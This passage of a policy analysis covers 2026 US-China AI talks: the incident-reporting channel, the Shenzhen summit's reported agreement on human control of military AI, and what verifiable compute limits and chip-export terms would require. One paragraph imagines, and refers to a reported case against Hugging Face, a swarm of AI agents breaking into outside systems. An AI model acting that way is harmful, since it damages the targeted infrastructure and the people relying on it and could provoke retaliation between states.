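The closest the United States and China have come to mutual restraint is an agreement to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led a first dialogue on AI. They held it during trade talks in New York, shortly before Trump received Xi in Washington. (Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, so it was the first only under the trade mechanism.)

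*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the US and Chinese governments then confirmed that they would hold another dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

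Suppose a swarm of American agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and could not easily tell whether it was an accident or sabotage. A quick warning from the US government, with the technical details needed to stop the agents, might prevent retaliation. But the government might hesitate to send it, because it would also reveal a weakness in an American model. And a government that had ordered an attack could send the same kind of warning to pass it off as an accident.

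Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the United States and China still have to decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them stays silent. They would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time was short in September and that they left the specifics for November. In the middle of that month, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

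Bessent had hoped for more, saying on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had also sounded ambitious, calling in an interview for joint "guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026).

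Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day that new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump suggested cooperating on super intelligence. The official Chinese account contains nothing else about AI, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

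Bessent described a firmer result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China understands the agreement the same way, it would be much broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

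It would also be hard for either country to verify, since an outsider can hardly tell whether an officer approved a strike or a machine chose it. If Bessent is right, the leading state has accepted an unverifiable limit. That would be only weak evidence against prediction 5, because generals have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons and the limit restricts the military use of AI, not its development.

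It is unclear whether the separate dialogue promised for November took place. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described it as due that month. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor the Chinese one mentions agreed tests or rules for the incident channel.

### What a binding deal would require

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had largely caught up, and each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite. A deal on AI would need some equivalent of both conditions, and China would also want relief from chip controls.

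Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. To verify a limit, the United States would need inspectors, or monitoring devices on the chips, in Chinese data centres, and China would need similar access to American ones, including to models that companies use only in-house. Both would worry that this access would be used for spying. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with less compute, so a limit on compute would have to fall over time or cover research as well.

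The deal might also have to last for many years, since Lifland expects safety research to take that long. But in Gan's main example, a mutual pause is worth the cost of monitoring for less than 19 months.

Easing chip controls would make monitoring harder. In Gan's scenario, a follower with more computing power catches up much faster, so the chips that would make the deal attractive to China would also give the United States less time to respond if China broke it.

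The two governments could reduce this problem by sending the chips in stages, and only to data centres under inspection. If China shut out the inspectors, deliveries would stop, though it would keep the chips it already had. The offer would also have to be good enough for China to want it. Bessent told CNBC that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own. He also thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If he is right, China would benefit greatly from better chips, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

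The gap between the countries matters because the leader would prefer to stop while it is ahead and the follower would prefer to stop after catching up. A cap somewhat above the frontier is a possible compromise. In the earlier worked example, the leader stands at 100 and the rival at 80, and each gains 10 points a month. With a cap at 130, the leader would arrive after three months and the rival after five, leaving the leader alone at the cap for two months. If chip controls halved the rival's speed, this would rise to seven months. If the gap were a few weeks and there were no chip controls, neither country would have much to lose by stopping at the cap.

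The gap is larger than that, at four to nine months. The United States would still give up its lead eventually, and it would do so only if it feared more capable AI more than it valued staying ahead. Trump and Bessent have said the opposite. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

A shared standard for testing models before release would be easier to agree on, because it would not change the gap between the United States and China or require the United States to sell more chips. Abiri thinks the two governments should discuss this next, because a channel for incidents helps only after something has gone wrong. California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that California could begin building trust with China while Washington moved more slowly, although a U.S. state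 cannot sign a treaty.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will also have their trade truce to discuss, which will run out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
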